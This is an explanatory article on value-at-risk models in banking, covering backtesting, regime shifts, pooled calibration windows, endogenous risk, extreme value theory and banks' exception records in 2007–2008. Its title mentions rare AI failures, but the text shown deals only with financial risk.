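# Value-at-risk models fitted to calm markets, their failure in 2007–2008, and what it implies for forecasts of rare AI failures

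## What value-at-risk measures and what a market regime is

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If a bank has a one-day 99% VaR of €10 million, its portfolio should lose more than €10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. Banks use VaR to set limits for their traders and to work out how much capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, they must hold against their trading. Some writers call the same figure a 1% VaR, after the chance of exceeding the loss rather than the chance of staying within it.

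In mathematical terms VaR is a quantile. Let F be the probability distribution of the portfolio's profit or loss over the period, given what the bank knows at the start. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, writes the definition in essentially this form:

VaR(α) = −F⁻¹(α)

Here α is the small probability, such as 0.01, and F⁻¹(α) is the result that the portfolio falls below with that probability. The minus sign turns a loss into a positive number. Nobody observes F directly, so a bank has to estimate it, nearly always from past prices. Most arguments about VaR are about that estimate.

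### From a daily report to a capital rule

Holton (2002), in *History of Value-at-Risk*, recounts that Harry Markowitz and A. D. Roy independently published measures of portfolio risk in 1952. Computers could not yet handle these measures at scale. Haldane (2009), in *Why banks failed the stress test*, dates VaR's start as a working tool to the stock market crash of October 1987. By 1989 Dennis Weatherstone, the chairman of JP Morgan, wanted a single "4:15 Report" on what the firm could lose if the next day turned out fairly bad. According to Holton, the papers for the bank's 4:15 pm treasury meeting included VaR figures from 1990. In October 1994 JP Morgan released the method for free under the name RiskMetrics. The release, described in MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001), included a fifty-page technical document and free data on volatility and correlation for roughly twenty markets.

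In 1993 the Basle (now Basel) Committee on Banking Supervision, a standing body of supervisors from the large industrial countries, proposed a standard formula for trading risk. Commentators told it that many banks already had better models. The Committee conceded, and its 1996 amendment to the international capital accord, in force from 1998, let banks use their own VaR models with a supervisor's approval. According to the Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), the capital charge was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR of the preceding sixty business days, with VaR calculated at the 99% level for a ten-day move in prices.

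### Computing a one-day 99% VaR

Take an invented portfolio worth €100 million, with €60 million in shares and €40 million in bonds. In historical simulation, the bank applies past market moves to today's positions and reads off a low quantile of the results. It first collects the daily returns on shares and bonds for the last 250 trading days, about a year. For each of those days it then works out what today's holdings would have gained or lost if the same moves had come again. On a day when shares fell 4% and bonds fell 0.25%, today's portfolio would have lost €2.4 million on the shares and €0.1 million on the bonds. Repeating this gives 250 hypothetical results, which the bank sorts from worst to best. The bad end of the list might look like this:

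| Rank | Shares that day | Bonds that day | Loss on today's portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.5% | −0.25% | €3.4 million |
| 2 | −5.0% | +0.25% | €2.9 million |
| 3 | −4.0% | −0.25% | €2.5 million |
| 4 | −3.5% | −0.25% | €2.2 million |
| 5 | −3.5% | +0.25% | €2.0 million |

One per cent of 250 days is two and a half, so the 99% VaR lies between the second and third worst results. A bank that uses the third worst has a VaR of €2.5 million, and one that averages the two has a VaR of €2.7 million. *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data* (Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier, 2009) describes historical simulation as the industry standard. The method is attractive partly because it needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

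The normal formula replaces the sorted list with a bell curve. Suppose the 250 results average about zero and have a standard deviation of €1 million. On a normal curve, 1% of outcomes lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the VaR is 2.33 × €1 million = €2.33 million. This is a little lower than the historical figure because the invented year has a fat tail, as real returns usually do. It contains more very large moves than a normal curve with the same standard deviation would produce.

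VaR does not measure how bad the worst days are. If the largest loss in the table were €30 million instead of €3.4 million, the third-worst result would still be €2.5 million, so the historical VaR would not change. The VaR from the normal formula would roughly double, to €5 million, because the larger loss would raise the standard deviation. Expected shortfall, the average loss on the days when the loss is beyond a given quantile, does measure the size of these losses. Over the two days worse than the VaR, it would rise from €3.15 million to €16.45 million.

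### The choices behind the number

Two banks with identical portfolios can report quite different VaRs because they make different choices, such as the confidence level and the horizon. JP Morgan's internal figure used a confidence level of 95%, while the capital rules require 99%. The higher level leaves less evidence for the estimate. Over 250 days, a 99% estimate rests on two or three observations and a 95% estimate on twelve or thirteen. Active traders usually use a one-day horizon, and long-term investors use a longer one. Regulators require ten days, so banks typically multiply the one-day figure by the square root of ten, which turns the €2.5 million above into €7.9 million. This is sound if each day's result is independent of the last and equally volatile.

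The bank estimates the model from a stretch of past data called the calibration window. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) reports windows of one to five years at banks, with an average of about three. The Basle Committee set a minimum of one year and acknowledged that a short window can give a very low VaR if it coincides with a long quiet spell, while a long window responds slowly when markets change. VaR can also jump when a day drops out of the window. When the worst day in the table becomes 251 days old, it drops out, the fourth-worst day becomes the third-worst, and VaR falls overnight from €2.5 million to €2.2 million, although neither the market nor the portfolio has changed.

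A bank can make that cutoff gradual by giving older data less weight. If each day counts 94% as much as the day after it, a return from a month earlier counts about a quarter as much as yesterday's. VaR then responds quickly to new returns, but older returns soon have little effect on it. The 1996 rules allowed weighting only if the "effective" window was at least a year, which ruled out weights that decline this quickly.

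Finally, the bank has to map each position to market factors, such as interest rates, exchange rates and share indices, whose histories it does have. For example, Nieppola (2009), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk Models*, explains that a bank can treat a ten-year bond as ten simpler bonds that each make a single payment. Without mapping, the normal method soon becomes unmanageable, because 1,000 separate instruments would need 500,500 variances and covariances. O'Brien and Szerszen note that large banks still have exposures to several thousand factors, and that an index may stand in for individual securities. When it does, the VaR leaves out the risk that a security falls while its index stays level, however good the data on the index.

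### Exceptions and backtesting

An exception is a day when the actual loss exceeds the VaR. Backtesting compares past VaR figures with actual results to see whether exceptions are as frequent and as scattered as expected. A 99% VaR should produce 2.5 exceptions in 250 days on average.

VaR refers to the positions held at the close of the day, but the next day's profit also reflects trades made in the meantime, and often fees. O'Brien and Szerszen point out that this extra income is usually positive and so hides some exceptions. Because of this mismatch, the Basle Committee urged banks in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) to compare VaR with both their actual results and the profit or loss that unchanged positions would have made.

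The same document set up three zones for models, based on how many exceptions supervisors count over the last 250 days. If there are too many, supervisors raise the multiplier of three in the capital charge. The right-hand columns below, calculated from the Committee's probabilities, show a model's chance of landing in each zone, depending on how often its exceptions really occur.

| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier | True rate 1% (accurate) | True rate 2% | True rate 3% |
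|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.4–3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

An accurate model almost never reaches the red zone. But a model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should still stays in the green zone 44% of the time, so a year in the green zone is weak evidence that a model is right. The Basel Committee acknowledged this and preferred an imperfect rule to judgement alone. Its *Internal models approach*, in the version effective from 2023, keeps the zones' exception counts for a bank's trading as a whole and renames the yellow zone amber.

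Statisticians have a more formal version of the same count. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test that asks whether the observed share of exceptions is too far from the intended one. With x exceptions in T days and an intended rate p, the statistic is

LR = 2 × [(T − x) × ln((1 − x/T) / (1 − p)) + x × ln((x/T) / p)]

The statistic equals zero when x/T equals p and grows as x/T moves away from p in either direction, so a model can also fail for being too cautious. An accurate model gives a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so 3.84 is the usual cut-off. For 250 days and p = 0.01, four exceptions give 0.77, six give 3.56 and seven give 5.50, so the test rejects a model for too many exceptions starting at seven. Like the zones, the test can miss an inaccurate model. Campbell cites Kupiec's finding that with one year of data,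 the test detects a model with a true exception rate of 3% only 65% of the time, and with two years, roughly 90% of the time.

Neither method accounts for when the exceptions happen. A bank with four exceptions in a year, all on consecutive days, is in the green zone and easily passes Kupiec's test, even though the first exception was a sign that the VaR was too low. Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test compares how often an exception follows another exception with how often one follows an ordinary day. In an accurate model the two rates are equal. In this example, an exception followed three of the four exceptions but only one of the 245 ordinary days, so the test statistic is about 23, above the same cut-off of 3.84.

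Berkowitz and colleagues argue that exceptions should be unpredictable, because a bank that could have predicted one should have put that information into its VaR. Christoffersen's test compares only adjacent days, so it can miss a cluster with gaps in it. Later tests use the number of days between exceptions, or check whether earlier exceptions and VaR figures help to predict new ones. In simulations by Berkowitz and colleagues, a test of this last type performed best overall.

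### Regimes, fat tails and ordinary swings in volatility

The Basle Committee described one case in which a bank with a sound model could enter the red zone. After "a major regime shift", many volatilities and correlations would move together, and the model could produce several exceptions before its estimates were updated. Because these exceptions would all have the same cause, a supervisor might only ask the bank to update its model quickly. The Committee wanted this leniency reserved for the most extraordinary circumstances.

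A regime is a period in which returns follow one roughly stable distribution, different from those before and after it. Richard Bookstaber, who had run risk management at Salomon Brothers, calls regimes "essentially different distributions" in a footnote to his evidence to the US Congress (Bookstaber (2009), in *Testimony of Richard Bookstaber*). He imagines two assets that moved strongly together for half of their history and strongly in opposite directions for the other half. Someone who pools the whole history finds almost no correlation and concludes that holding both assets spreads the risk, although the two were strongly correlated, positively or negatively, in each half. A regime can therefore change when the correlation between assets changes, even if each asset's volatility stays the same.

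A change of regime differs from a fat tail, though the two are easy to confuse. In a single fat-tailed distribution, huge losses are more common than on a normal curve, but every day is a draw from the same distribution. Huge losses occur at scattered dates, and a long enough record will show how frequent they are. With two regimes, large losses bunch together in the turbulent one, and more years of data from the calm one add no information about it. A histogram can't distinguish the two cases, because pooling a calm normal distribution with a turbulent one also produces fat tails, but the order of the days can. Shuffling the dates removes the bunching from a record with two regimes, but leaves a record of independent draws from one fat-tailed distribution looking much the same.

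Bunching alone doesn't prove a change of regime either, because volatility rises and falls all the time. The standard description of those swings is the GARCH model, in which tomorrow's volatility depends on recent volatility and on the latest shock. With invented coefficients, and returns in per cent, a simple version is:

tomorrow's variance = 0.02 + 0.08 × (today's return)² + 0.90 × today's variance

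Volatility (the square root of the variance) averages about 1% a day in the long run. If the market falls 4% when volatility is at that level, volatility rises to about 1.5% the next day. On average, the extra variance then halves in about 34 trading days. A GARCH model can therefore produce both calm and rough periods with fixed coefficients, and volatility keeps drifting back to the same long-run level. After a regime change, the long-run level or the correlations are different, so it is a mistake to wait for the old conditions to return.

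Nobody can reliably tell a new regime from an ordinary burst of volatility in its first week. Comparing markets helps somewhat. Berkowitz and colleagues found bursts of volatility in the daily results of all four trading desks they studied at one large bank, but not necessarily at the same time. That pattern fits local shocks or changed positions better than a regime change across markets.

In their basic forms, historical simulation and the normal formula are single-regime models, which treat past and future data as draws from one distribution. A regime-switching model instead has two or more distributions and probabilities of moving between them. The Basle Committee knew about the limitation of single-regime models when it allowed VaR in the capital rules. It wrote in 1996 that no VaR model would be immune to a shift in market behaviour, because all of them rely on past data, and it chose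 the multiplier of three partly because volatilities and correlations "can change abruptly".

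## Why a tail estimate from one regime fails in another

A hypothetical market with two regimes shows how large the error can become. Its daily returns are normally distributed with a mean of zero in both regimes, but the standard deviation is 1% in calm periods and 3% in a crisis. A bank invested in this market that calibrates its model only on calm days will estimate a 99% VaR of 2.33% of the portfolio's value, which is correct as long as the calm lasts.

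Once the crisis starts, a loss of 2.33% is only 0.78 standard deviations below the mean, and normally distributed returns fall further than that on 22% of days. A year of crisis would produce about 55 exceptions instead of two or three, and the average loss on exception days would rise from 2.7% to 4.0%.

The general formula needs only the ratio of the true volatility to the volatility in the model. If that ratio is k, then

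exception rate = Φ(−2.33/k)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a 99.9% VaR, 3.09 replaces 2.33.

| k | Exception rate, 99% VaR | Exceptions in 250 days | Exception rate, 99.9% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.5 | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 6.0% | 15 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 12.2% | 31 | 6.1% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 55 | 15.1% |
| 5 | 32.1% | 80 | 26.8% |

Even a volatility estimate that is too low by a third (k = 1.5) produces six times as many exceptions as it should. A stricter confidence level makes exceptions rarer, but the model then understates their probability by a larger factor, because the probability of a loss further out in the tail depends more on the width of the curve. With k = 3, exceptions are 22 times as frequent as the model states at 99% and about 150 times as frequent at 99.9%.

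A threefold change in volatility is plausible. In *The Emperor has no Clothes*, an early critique of VaR, Daníelsson (2001) finds that average daily volatility in the second half of the twentieth century moved between 0.5% and almost 2% within a few years.

### Pooling calm and crisis data

An obvious remedy is to use a longer record that includes crises. Suppose 5% of the days in the record are crisis days. The pooled 99% VaR, v (in per cent), then solves

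0.95 × Φ(−v) + 0.05 × Φ(−v/3) = 0.01

which gives about 2.9%. This is too high in calm periods, when exceptions occur on only one day in 560 or so. It is far too low in a crisis, when they occur on about 17% of days and a correct VaR would be 7.0%. Over the whole record the rate is exactly 1%, so the pooled figure would pass Kupiec's test, although five in six of the exceptions fall within the crises.

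Pooling helps more at 99.9%, where it raises the VaR from 3.1% to about 6.2%, but the estimate is still a poor guide to a crisis. Losses above 6.2% almost never happen on calm days, so nearly all of them fall on the 5% of days that are crisis days, when they occur 2% of the time instead of the intended 0.1%. The estimate also depends heavily on the share of crisis days, which cannot be determined from a record containing one or two crises. If the share is 2%, the 99.9% VaR is 4.9%, and if it is 10%, the VaR is 7.0%.

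The same arithmetic applies to a bank whose window rolls forward into a crisis. After five weeks, the 25 crisis days make up a tenth of a one-year window. The 99% VaR has risen to about 3.9%, and exceptions still occur on one crisis day in ten. In a five-year window, those 25 days are only 2% of the data, so the VaR has risen only slightly, to 2.5%, and exceptions occur on one crisis day in five. After the crisis ends, VaR is too high because the crisis days are still in the window.

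### Why a clean backtest gives no warning

A model fitted to calm days is accurate on calm days, so, like any accurate model, it has an 89% chance of landing in the Basel green zone when tested on them. That chance would be the same whether volatility in the next crisis was 2%, 3% or 10%, so a green-zone result in calm times is no evidence of how the model will do in a crisis. Clean records from many banks add little, because the banks all traded through the same calm period.

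How likely is a window to miss crises altogether? Suppose that on each calm day there is a 1 in 2,500 chance that a crisis starts, so that calm lasts ten years on average. (If crises also make up 5% of all days, each lasts about 130 trading days, or half a year.) A window of N days that opens in calm then stays free of crisis with probability

(1 − 1/2,500)^N

If crises arrive at random, on average once a decade, a window of 250 trading days has a 90% chance of containing none, and a window of 1,250 days has a 61% chance. Even ten years of data would contain no crisis 37% of the time. For a 95% chance of including at least one, a bank would need about thirty years of data, much of it from markets and products that have since changed. Those thirty years might still include only one crisis, which need not resemble the next.

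Backtesting eventually detects the change by counting the losses that exceed VaR. If the bank keeps using the VaR it estimated in the calm regime, the fifth such exception of the crisis comes after about 23 trading days on average and the tenth after about 46, so a bank that began with none would reach the red zone in roughly nine weeks. Regime-switching models can react sooner, because they revise the probability of a crisis after every return.

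### Correlations that cancel out

Pooling does something worse to correlations. With volatility, the pooled estimate at least lies on the right side of the calm one. With correlations it may not even do that, as Bookstaber's example of the two assets shows. To put invented numbers on his example, let the correlation ρ be +0.8 in one half of the history and −0.8 in the other. Each asset has a daily standard deviation of 1%, and the bank puts half its money in each. The portfolio's standard deviation is

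√((1 + ρ)/2) × 1%

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the portfolio | 99% VaR |
|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 0.95% | 2.21% |
| −0.8 | 0.32% | 0.74% |
| 0 (both halves pooled) | 0.71% | 1.64% |

The pooled VaR of 1.64% does not match the risk in either half. Losses exceed it on 4.1% of days when the assets move together and on almost none when they move apart. Historical simulation does somewhat better because it replays the joint moves of each past day and needs no correlation estimate, but its VaR of 1.95% is still too low for the first half and much too high for the second.

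Assuming a high correlation as a precaution does not work for every portfolio either. If the bank owns one asset and has sold the other short, so that it gains when the other falls, the order of risk in the table reverses, and the position is nearly hedged at +0.8 and most dangerous at −0.8.

Correlations between share markets do tend to rise when markets fall. Daníelsson reproduces figures from a 1994 study by Erb and colleagues, who sorted monthly returns by whether markets were rising or falling. The correlation between American and German shares was 0.09 in months when both markets rose and 0.52 in months when both fell. Sorting returns this way itself distorts correlations, so neither figure is reliable on its own. But if returns came from a single normal distribution centred on zero, the distortion would be the same in rising and falling months, so it cannot easily explain so wide a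 gap.

### Risk that traders create themselves

Daníelsson argues that most risk models make the basic mistake of treating a crisis as something that comes from outside the market. A meteorologist can forecast a storm without affecting it, but a risk forecast changes what traders do, which changes prices. In ordinary times this hardly matters, because some people sell while others buy and their actions roughly cancel. In a crisis, many of them want to make the same trade. His corollary to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical relationship breaks down once policy relies on it, is that "a risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes."

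Risk created by the reactions of market participants themselves is endogenous risk. The argument runs as follows:

1. A piece of bad news lowers prices and raises measured volatility.
2. VaR rises, and some institutions find themselves above their limits. Others have lost capital, or face lenders who want more collateral.
3. They sell. If volatility triples and a bank has to keep VaR at a fixed share of its capital, a €300 million portfolio must shrink to €100 million, even before counting any loss of capital.
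4. The sales lower prices and raise volatility again, which brings more institutions to their limits.

Daníelsson's main example is the Russian debt default of August 1998. After several quiet years, he writes, most institutions used similar models and often similar limits. When the crisis came, volatility for some assets rose from 16 to 40, and institutions moved together from volatile assets into stable ones. By the formula above, with volatility 2.5 times higher, losses would have exceeded a 99% VaR set beforehand on about 18% of days. His other example, the crash of October 1987, doesn't involve VaR. Many investors then used "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling share futures as prices fell, and the futures market stopped working properly when they all tried to sell at once. He accepts that regulation played no direct role in the crash.

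Bookstaber describes how such selling spreads to assets with no economic connection to the original news. Investors who have borrowed heavily and must raise cash sell whatever they can. When the price of silver collapsed in 1980, the Hunt family sold cattle they owned to meet demands for cash on their silver positions, and for a time the silver and cattle markets moved together. Past prices would not have shown that correlation, because it came from one family's holdings.

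Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, compare the process to the swaying of London's Millennium Bridge. When a gust of wind moved the bridge a little, pedestrians all shifted their weight to keep their balance, which pushed it further, and it went on swaying after the wind had dropped. Their mathematical model has banks that are indifferent to risk but must keep VaR no higher than their capital, and other investors who buy more as prices fall. In slightly simplified notation, volatility works out as

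σ = σ₀ × w × e^(−w) × Ei(w)

Here σ₀ is the volatility that outside shocks alone would produce, and Ei is the exponential integral. The variable w is the size of the other investors relative to the banks' capital, so it rises when banks lose money. If σ₀ is 40% a year, as in the paper's illustration, volatility is 28% when w is 1 and 59% when w is 3. When banks lose two thirds of their capital, raising w from 1 to 3, volatility therefore more than doubles even though the outside shocks are no larger. If the banks disappear, volatility returns to 40%.

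The 28% matters as much as the 59% because well-capitalised banks absorb shocks, which keeps volatility below the level that the shocks alone would produce. Volatility measured in a calm calibration window may therefore be low because of the banks' capacity to take risk, which shrinks in a crisis. A longer window that includes past crises would not fix the problem if each crisis depends on who holds what at the time, and with how much borrowed money.

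A model of this kind proves only that the mechanism is possible. The same is true of the simulations in *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2004), where a VaR limit on traders made prices lower on average and more volatile.

Better evidence comes from crowded trades, in which many investors hold the same position. In *VaR Is From Mars, Capital Is From Venus* (2009), Christopher Finger of the risk-software company RiskMetrics reviewed one such case, involving two neighbouring slices of an index of companies' credit risk. One slice bore the first losses from defaults and the other bore the next. Their prices normally had a correlation of 80–90%. Many investors had sold insurance on the first slice and bought it on the second, which earned a steady premium and looked hedged. In early May 2005, probably after rating agencies downgraded Ford and General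 Motors, some of them closed their positions. This pushed the two prices apart and caused losses for the other investors, who then closed their positions too. The index itself hardly moved. Finger concludes that no model using historical data would have predicted the losses, but that dealers who saw their customers making the same trade might have.

A common defence of VaR is that it works in "normal markets", but this is circular unless "normal" is defined. Finger uses the case to define a normal market as one that institutions' actions do not move. Returns in such a market need not follow a normal distribution, but history is a reasonable basis for forecasting them. By this definition, a bank cannot tell from its own price data whether the market is still normal. It needs to know other people's positions, which is why both Finger and Bookstaber wanted regulators to watch for crowded trades.

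A second case comes from the start of the 2007–2008 crisis. On 7, 8 and 9 August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to buy some shares and sell others short suffered unprecedented losses, although the share market as a whole moved little on the first two days. Much of the price movement behind these losses reversed on 10 August. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, reconstructed the week by simulating a simple strategy that buys the previous day's losers and sells its winners. They suggest that one large fund or bank trading desk closed its positions in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on credit, and that the resulting price moves led similar funds to cut theirs. They call this explanation tentative because they had no access to any fund's trades. The quick reversal supports it, since bad news about companies would have lowered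 prices for longer.

### Did VaR limits force the selling?

Crowded trades and forced selling are fairly well documented, but it is harder to show that VaR itself drives them. The daily records of five large American banks give serious reason to doubt it. O'Brien and Szerszen found that these banks' VaRs rose together during the crisis, as the theory predicts, but took months to do so. They doubt that such a slow adjustment could have had strong feedback effects on prices.

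The banks cannot have cut their positions in step with the market, because their daily profits and losses became much more volatile and exceptions came in clusters. A bank that sold as volatility rose, to stay within its limit, would have reported a steady VaR, but its daily profits and losses would have stayed fairly steady too.

Dividing VaR by total assets removes most of this ambiguity. Adrian and Shin calculated this ratio for eight large American banks and securities firms in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (2014). It peaked in June 2009, six months after the volatility implied by option prices. They attributed the lag to the windows of past data used to calculate VaR.

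Their data also contain the best evidence for the opposing view. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, the firms' leverage (assets divided by equity capital) fell by more than five of its pre-crisis standard deviations, while the ratio of VaR to equity barely changed. We would expect this if firms keep VaR in line with capital. The longer record of five Wall Street investment banks fits this pattern less closely. There, a 1% rise in VaR per dollar of assets went with a fall in leverage of about 0.4–0.5%, rather than the 1% that a strict rule implies.

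Leverage had dropped sharply well before measured VaR peaked, which suggests that something faster than the firms' published VaR prompted the sales. Pressure from lenders is a plausible cause. In Adrian and Shin's model, creditors set the limit on leverage, and they can demand more collateral on a loan without waiting for the borrower's VaR to change. The feedback argument requires some constraint that tightens when prices fall, but it doesn't have to be a bank's own VaR.

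Selling also has to be one-sided to move prices. *Estimating Bank Trading Risk* (O'Brien and Berkowitz, 2007) estimated the market exposures of six large American banks from their daily trading revenue between 1998 and 2003. Banks held both long and short positions, and apart from interest rates, their exposures had little in common. If all six had cut their risk at once, some would have been selling what others were buying. This counts against Daníelsson's picture of institutions that all react alike, at least for these banks in those years. It is weaker evidence about 2007, when several large banks held the same kind of mortgage securities, or about hedge funds, which the study didn't cover.

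The narrow claim that VaR limits set off the selling of 2007–2008 therefore has weak support. The broader claim still holds, because calm prices contain little information about forced sales, whether a risk limit or a lender forces them. The distinction therefore makes little difference when estimating a tail.

### What extreme value theory can repair

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It is the standard answer to the complaint that VaR models rely on the normal curve. Its central result is that for a wide class of distributions, losses beyond a high threshold u follow roughly the same form, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like:

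P(loss > u + y, given loss > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

A bank can estimate the scale β and the shape ξ from its worst few per cent of days, then use the formula to extrapolate to losses larger than any in the record. A positive ξ means a fat tail. As ξ approaches zero, the tail becomes exponential, which is also the limit for a normal curve.

Extreme value theory corrects a real fault in the normal formula, which understates extreme losses when returns have fat tails. If returns come from a single Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 1%, the true 99.9% VaR is 5.1%, but the normal formula gives 3.1%. With enough data, extreme value theory would recover most of the difference. In Daníelsson's tests on daily prices from the 1990s, it was the most accurate method at 99.9%, although models based on the normal curve generally did best at 95%.

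Fitting the tail more accurately cannot correct for a change of regime, because the fit assumes that past and future losses come from the same distribution. In the invented market, calm returns are normal, so a perfect fit to calm data would return the 3.1% that the bank already had. A fat tail in the calm data gives some protection, but not enough. If volatility triples in the Student's t market, exceptions to a perfectly estimated 99% VaR occur on 14% of days, compared with 22% in the normal case. For the 99.9% VaR, the rate is 3.8%, compared with 15% in the normal case, but 3.8% is still 38 times the intended rate.

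Fitting the tail to pooled data from calm and crisis periods runs into the earlier difficulty. In the invented market with 5% crisis days, more than 99% of losses above 4% happen in crises, so the tail estimate would describe crises. But ten years of data would contain only about 125 crisis days, quite possibly all from one episode, and using them to fit the tail would mean assuming that they represent all crises. The estimate would also be a long-run average, too high on calm days and too low during crises.

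Finger argues that a risk model should forecast volatility before estimating the shape of the tail, just as nobody would study the extremes of schoolchildren's heights before asking how old the children are. He also says that models with fat tails but no volatility forecast do categorically worse than models that assume a normal distribution but react to the market. He offers no test of this, and his employer's own method was reactive. Bookstaber adds that a fatter tail brings more parameters to get wrong and gives a risk manager little guidance beyond "be careful".

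One can forecast volatility with a GARCH model, divide each return by its forecast volatility, and apply extreme value theory to the scaled returns. The whole estimated tail then widens when markets become more volatile. O'Brien and Szerszen used this method to estimate expected shortfall from the banks' own trading results. Before the crisis, the estimates were reasonably close to the average loss on exception days. During the crisis, they were imprecise and too low, partly because the volatility forecasts were also performing poorly.

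## What market history and banks' daily records show

In mid-2007, banks were using VaR models typically fitted to one to five years of data. Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, measured how unusual those years had been. He compared British data for 1998–2007, which he called the "Golden Decade", with records going back to 1857 for most of the economy and about three centuries for shares and government bonds.

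The economy had been unusually steady in the Golden Decade. By Haldane's figures, the long-run standard deviation was about 4 times as large for GDP growth, 5 times for unemployment, 7 times for inflation and 12 times for earnings growth. This stability affected stress tests as well as VaR. British supervisors required banks to simulate a shock expected once in 25 years. A bank that looked back 25 years from 2007 would have found that GDP growth was −1.4% at worst, but the average 1-in-25-year result over the whole record was −3.8%.

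The contrast is weaker for market prices, which matter more for trading VaR. The standard deviation of monthly changes in British share prices was 4.1% both in the Golden Decade and over three centuries. The decade was not calm throughout, since it included the fall in internet shares after 2000, but it lacked extreme moves. Kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variation comes from very large moves, was 16 times as high in the long-run data as in the decade for share prices, and 10 times as high for government bond yields.

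Haldane notes that, measured against the standard deviation of the Golden Decade, the three worst months on record for British shares would have been events of 12.7, 6.9 and 6.5 standard deviations. Two of them fell in the South Sea Bubble of 1720 and the other was October 1987. The long-run data have the same standard deviation, so they would give nearly the same numbers. These months look impossible because the calculation assumes a normal curve. The three centuries of share data are also skewed upwards, so some of their kurtosis comes from very large monthly gains, which do not hurt a bank that owns shares.

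The claim that banks fitted their models to unusually calm markets is stronger for short windows than for Haldane's full decade. A three-year window ending in June 2007 contained none of the fall in internet shares, which the full decade included.

Thin tails matter most to firms that sell protection against large falls. Haldane estimated that a firm pricing such protection from Golden Decade data would have charged about 45% too little to cover any fall in British shares, and nearly 90% too little to cover only falls of more than half.

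He also calculated a 90% VaR from the share prices of several large British banks. When he added data from August 2007 onwards, this VaR rose by almost 60% on average and more than doubled for some banks. These figures measure possible losses to the banks' shareholders rather than losses on the banks' trading. Because the second calculation pools calm and crisis data, the increase understates how much the risk rose during the crisis.

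### Moves of 25 standard deviations

In August 2007 David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, told the *Financial Times* that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A longer quotation in Salmon's *One Question for David Viniar* suggests he meant losses in computer-driven investing, probably in the week that Khandani and Lo later reconstructed.

Haldane calculated that, on a normal curve, a daily loss of 7.26 standard deviations should happen about once in the age of the universe. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues calculated in *How unlucky is 25-sigma?* that a loss of 25 standard deviations should happen about once in 10¹³⁵ years. Bad luck can't explain losses that improbable, so the estimated standard deviation was wrong, the normal curve was wrong, or both were.

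A fat tail alone would not explain the remark. Under the Student's t distribution used earlier, with four degrees of freedom, a loss of 25 standard deviations would still occur on only one day in about 500,000, or once in roughly 2,100 years. Several in a row would be virtually impossible if the days were independent, so a run of them suggests that volatility had changed. For a loss that large to occur on 1 day in 100, true volatility would have to be nearly eleven times the estimate.

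Salmon objected that markets had been volatile, but not *that* volatile. This is true of the share market as a whole, but a hedged portfolio can become far more volatile while the market stays fairly quiet. Suppose a fund owns one share and has sold a similar one short. If the correlation between the two falls from 0.99 to zero, the fund's volatility rises tenfold, although neither share has become more volatile. Such a failed hedge fits the August losses well. If so, the losses measured 25 standard deviations because the fund's estimate of its volatility was too small, and the figure is little evidence of how rare the event was.

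In January 2015, Viniar's successor, Harvey Schwartz, similarly called a jump in the Swiss franc "something like a 20-plus standard deviation move", according to Business Standard's *Fat-tailed statements*. Switzerland's central bank had been holding the franc down, so the small standard deviation before the jump reflected a policy the bank could abandon overnight.

### The record of five large American banks

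Five large American banks gave the Federal Reserve their daily VaR figures and trading results from the early 2000s (2005 for one bank) through the crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen compared each day's 99% VaR with the next day's result. They dated the crisis from June 2007, around the time the market for new mortgage securities began to collapse.

Over the whole sample, four of the five banks had exception rates that did not differ significantly from 1%, so a supervisor who only counted exceptions would have passed them. But almost all the exceptions came in the crisis, and tests at every bank firmly rejected the hypothesis that exceptions were independent of one another. This pattern is expected when data from calm and crisis periods are pooled.

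| Bank | Exception rate before the crisis | Exception rate in the crisis | Growth in the actual 1% loss | Growth in average VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 6.7 times | 2.3 times |
| 2 | 0% | 10.0% | 59 times | 2.2 times |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 5.4 times | 2.3 times |
| 4 | 0% | 5.1% | 22 times | 1.9 times |
| 5 | 0% | 2.7% | not reported | 1.9 times |

The "actual 1% loss" is the loss that a bank actually exceeded on 1% of days. The growth figures, calculated from O'Brien and Szerszen's data, compare the crisis with the period before it. All five banks' VaRs roughly doubled. The actual 1% loss grew more than twice as fast as VaR at banks 1 and 3, and many times as fast at banks 2 and 4.

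Exception rates don't show how large the worst losses were. On one day, bank 2's loss exceeded its VaR by 38 times the bank's average VaR for the crisis. Bank 4 had a loss that exceeded its VaR by 26 times its own average.

The published charts end in December 2008, about 390 trading days after the crisis began. If the sample is about that long, the crisis figure for the 1% loss depends on roughly four days at each bank. To hide the banks' identities, O'Brien and Szerszen divided each bank's figures by the standard deviation of its own results. This doesn't affect the exception rates or growth figures, but it prevents readers from working out the banks' dollar losses or matching a record to a named bank.

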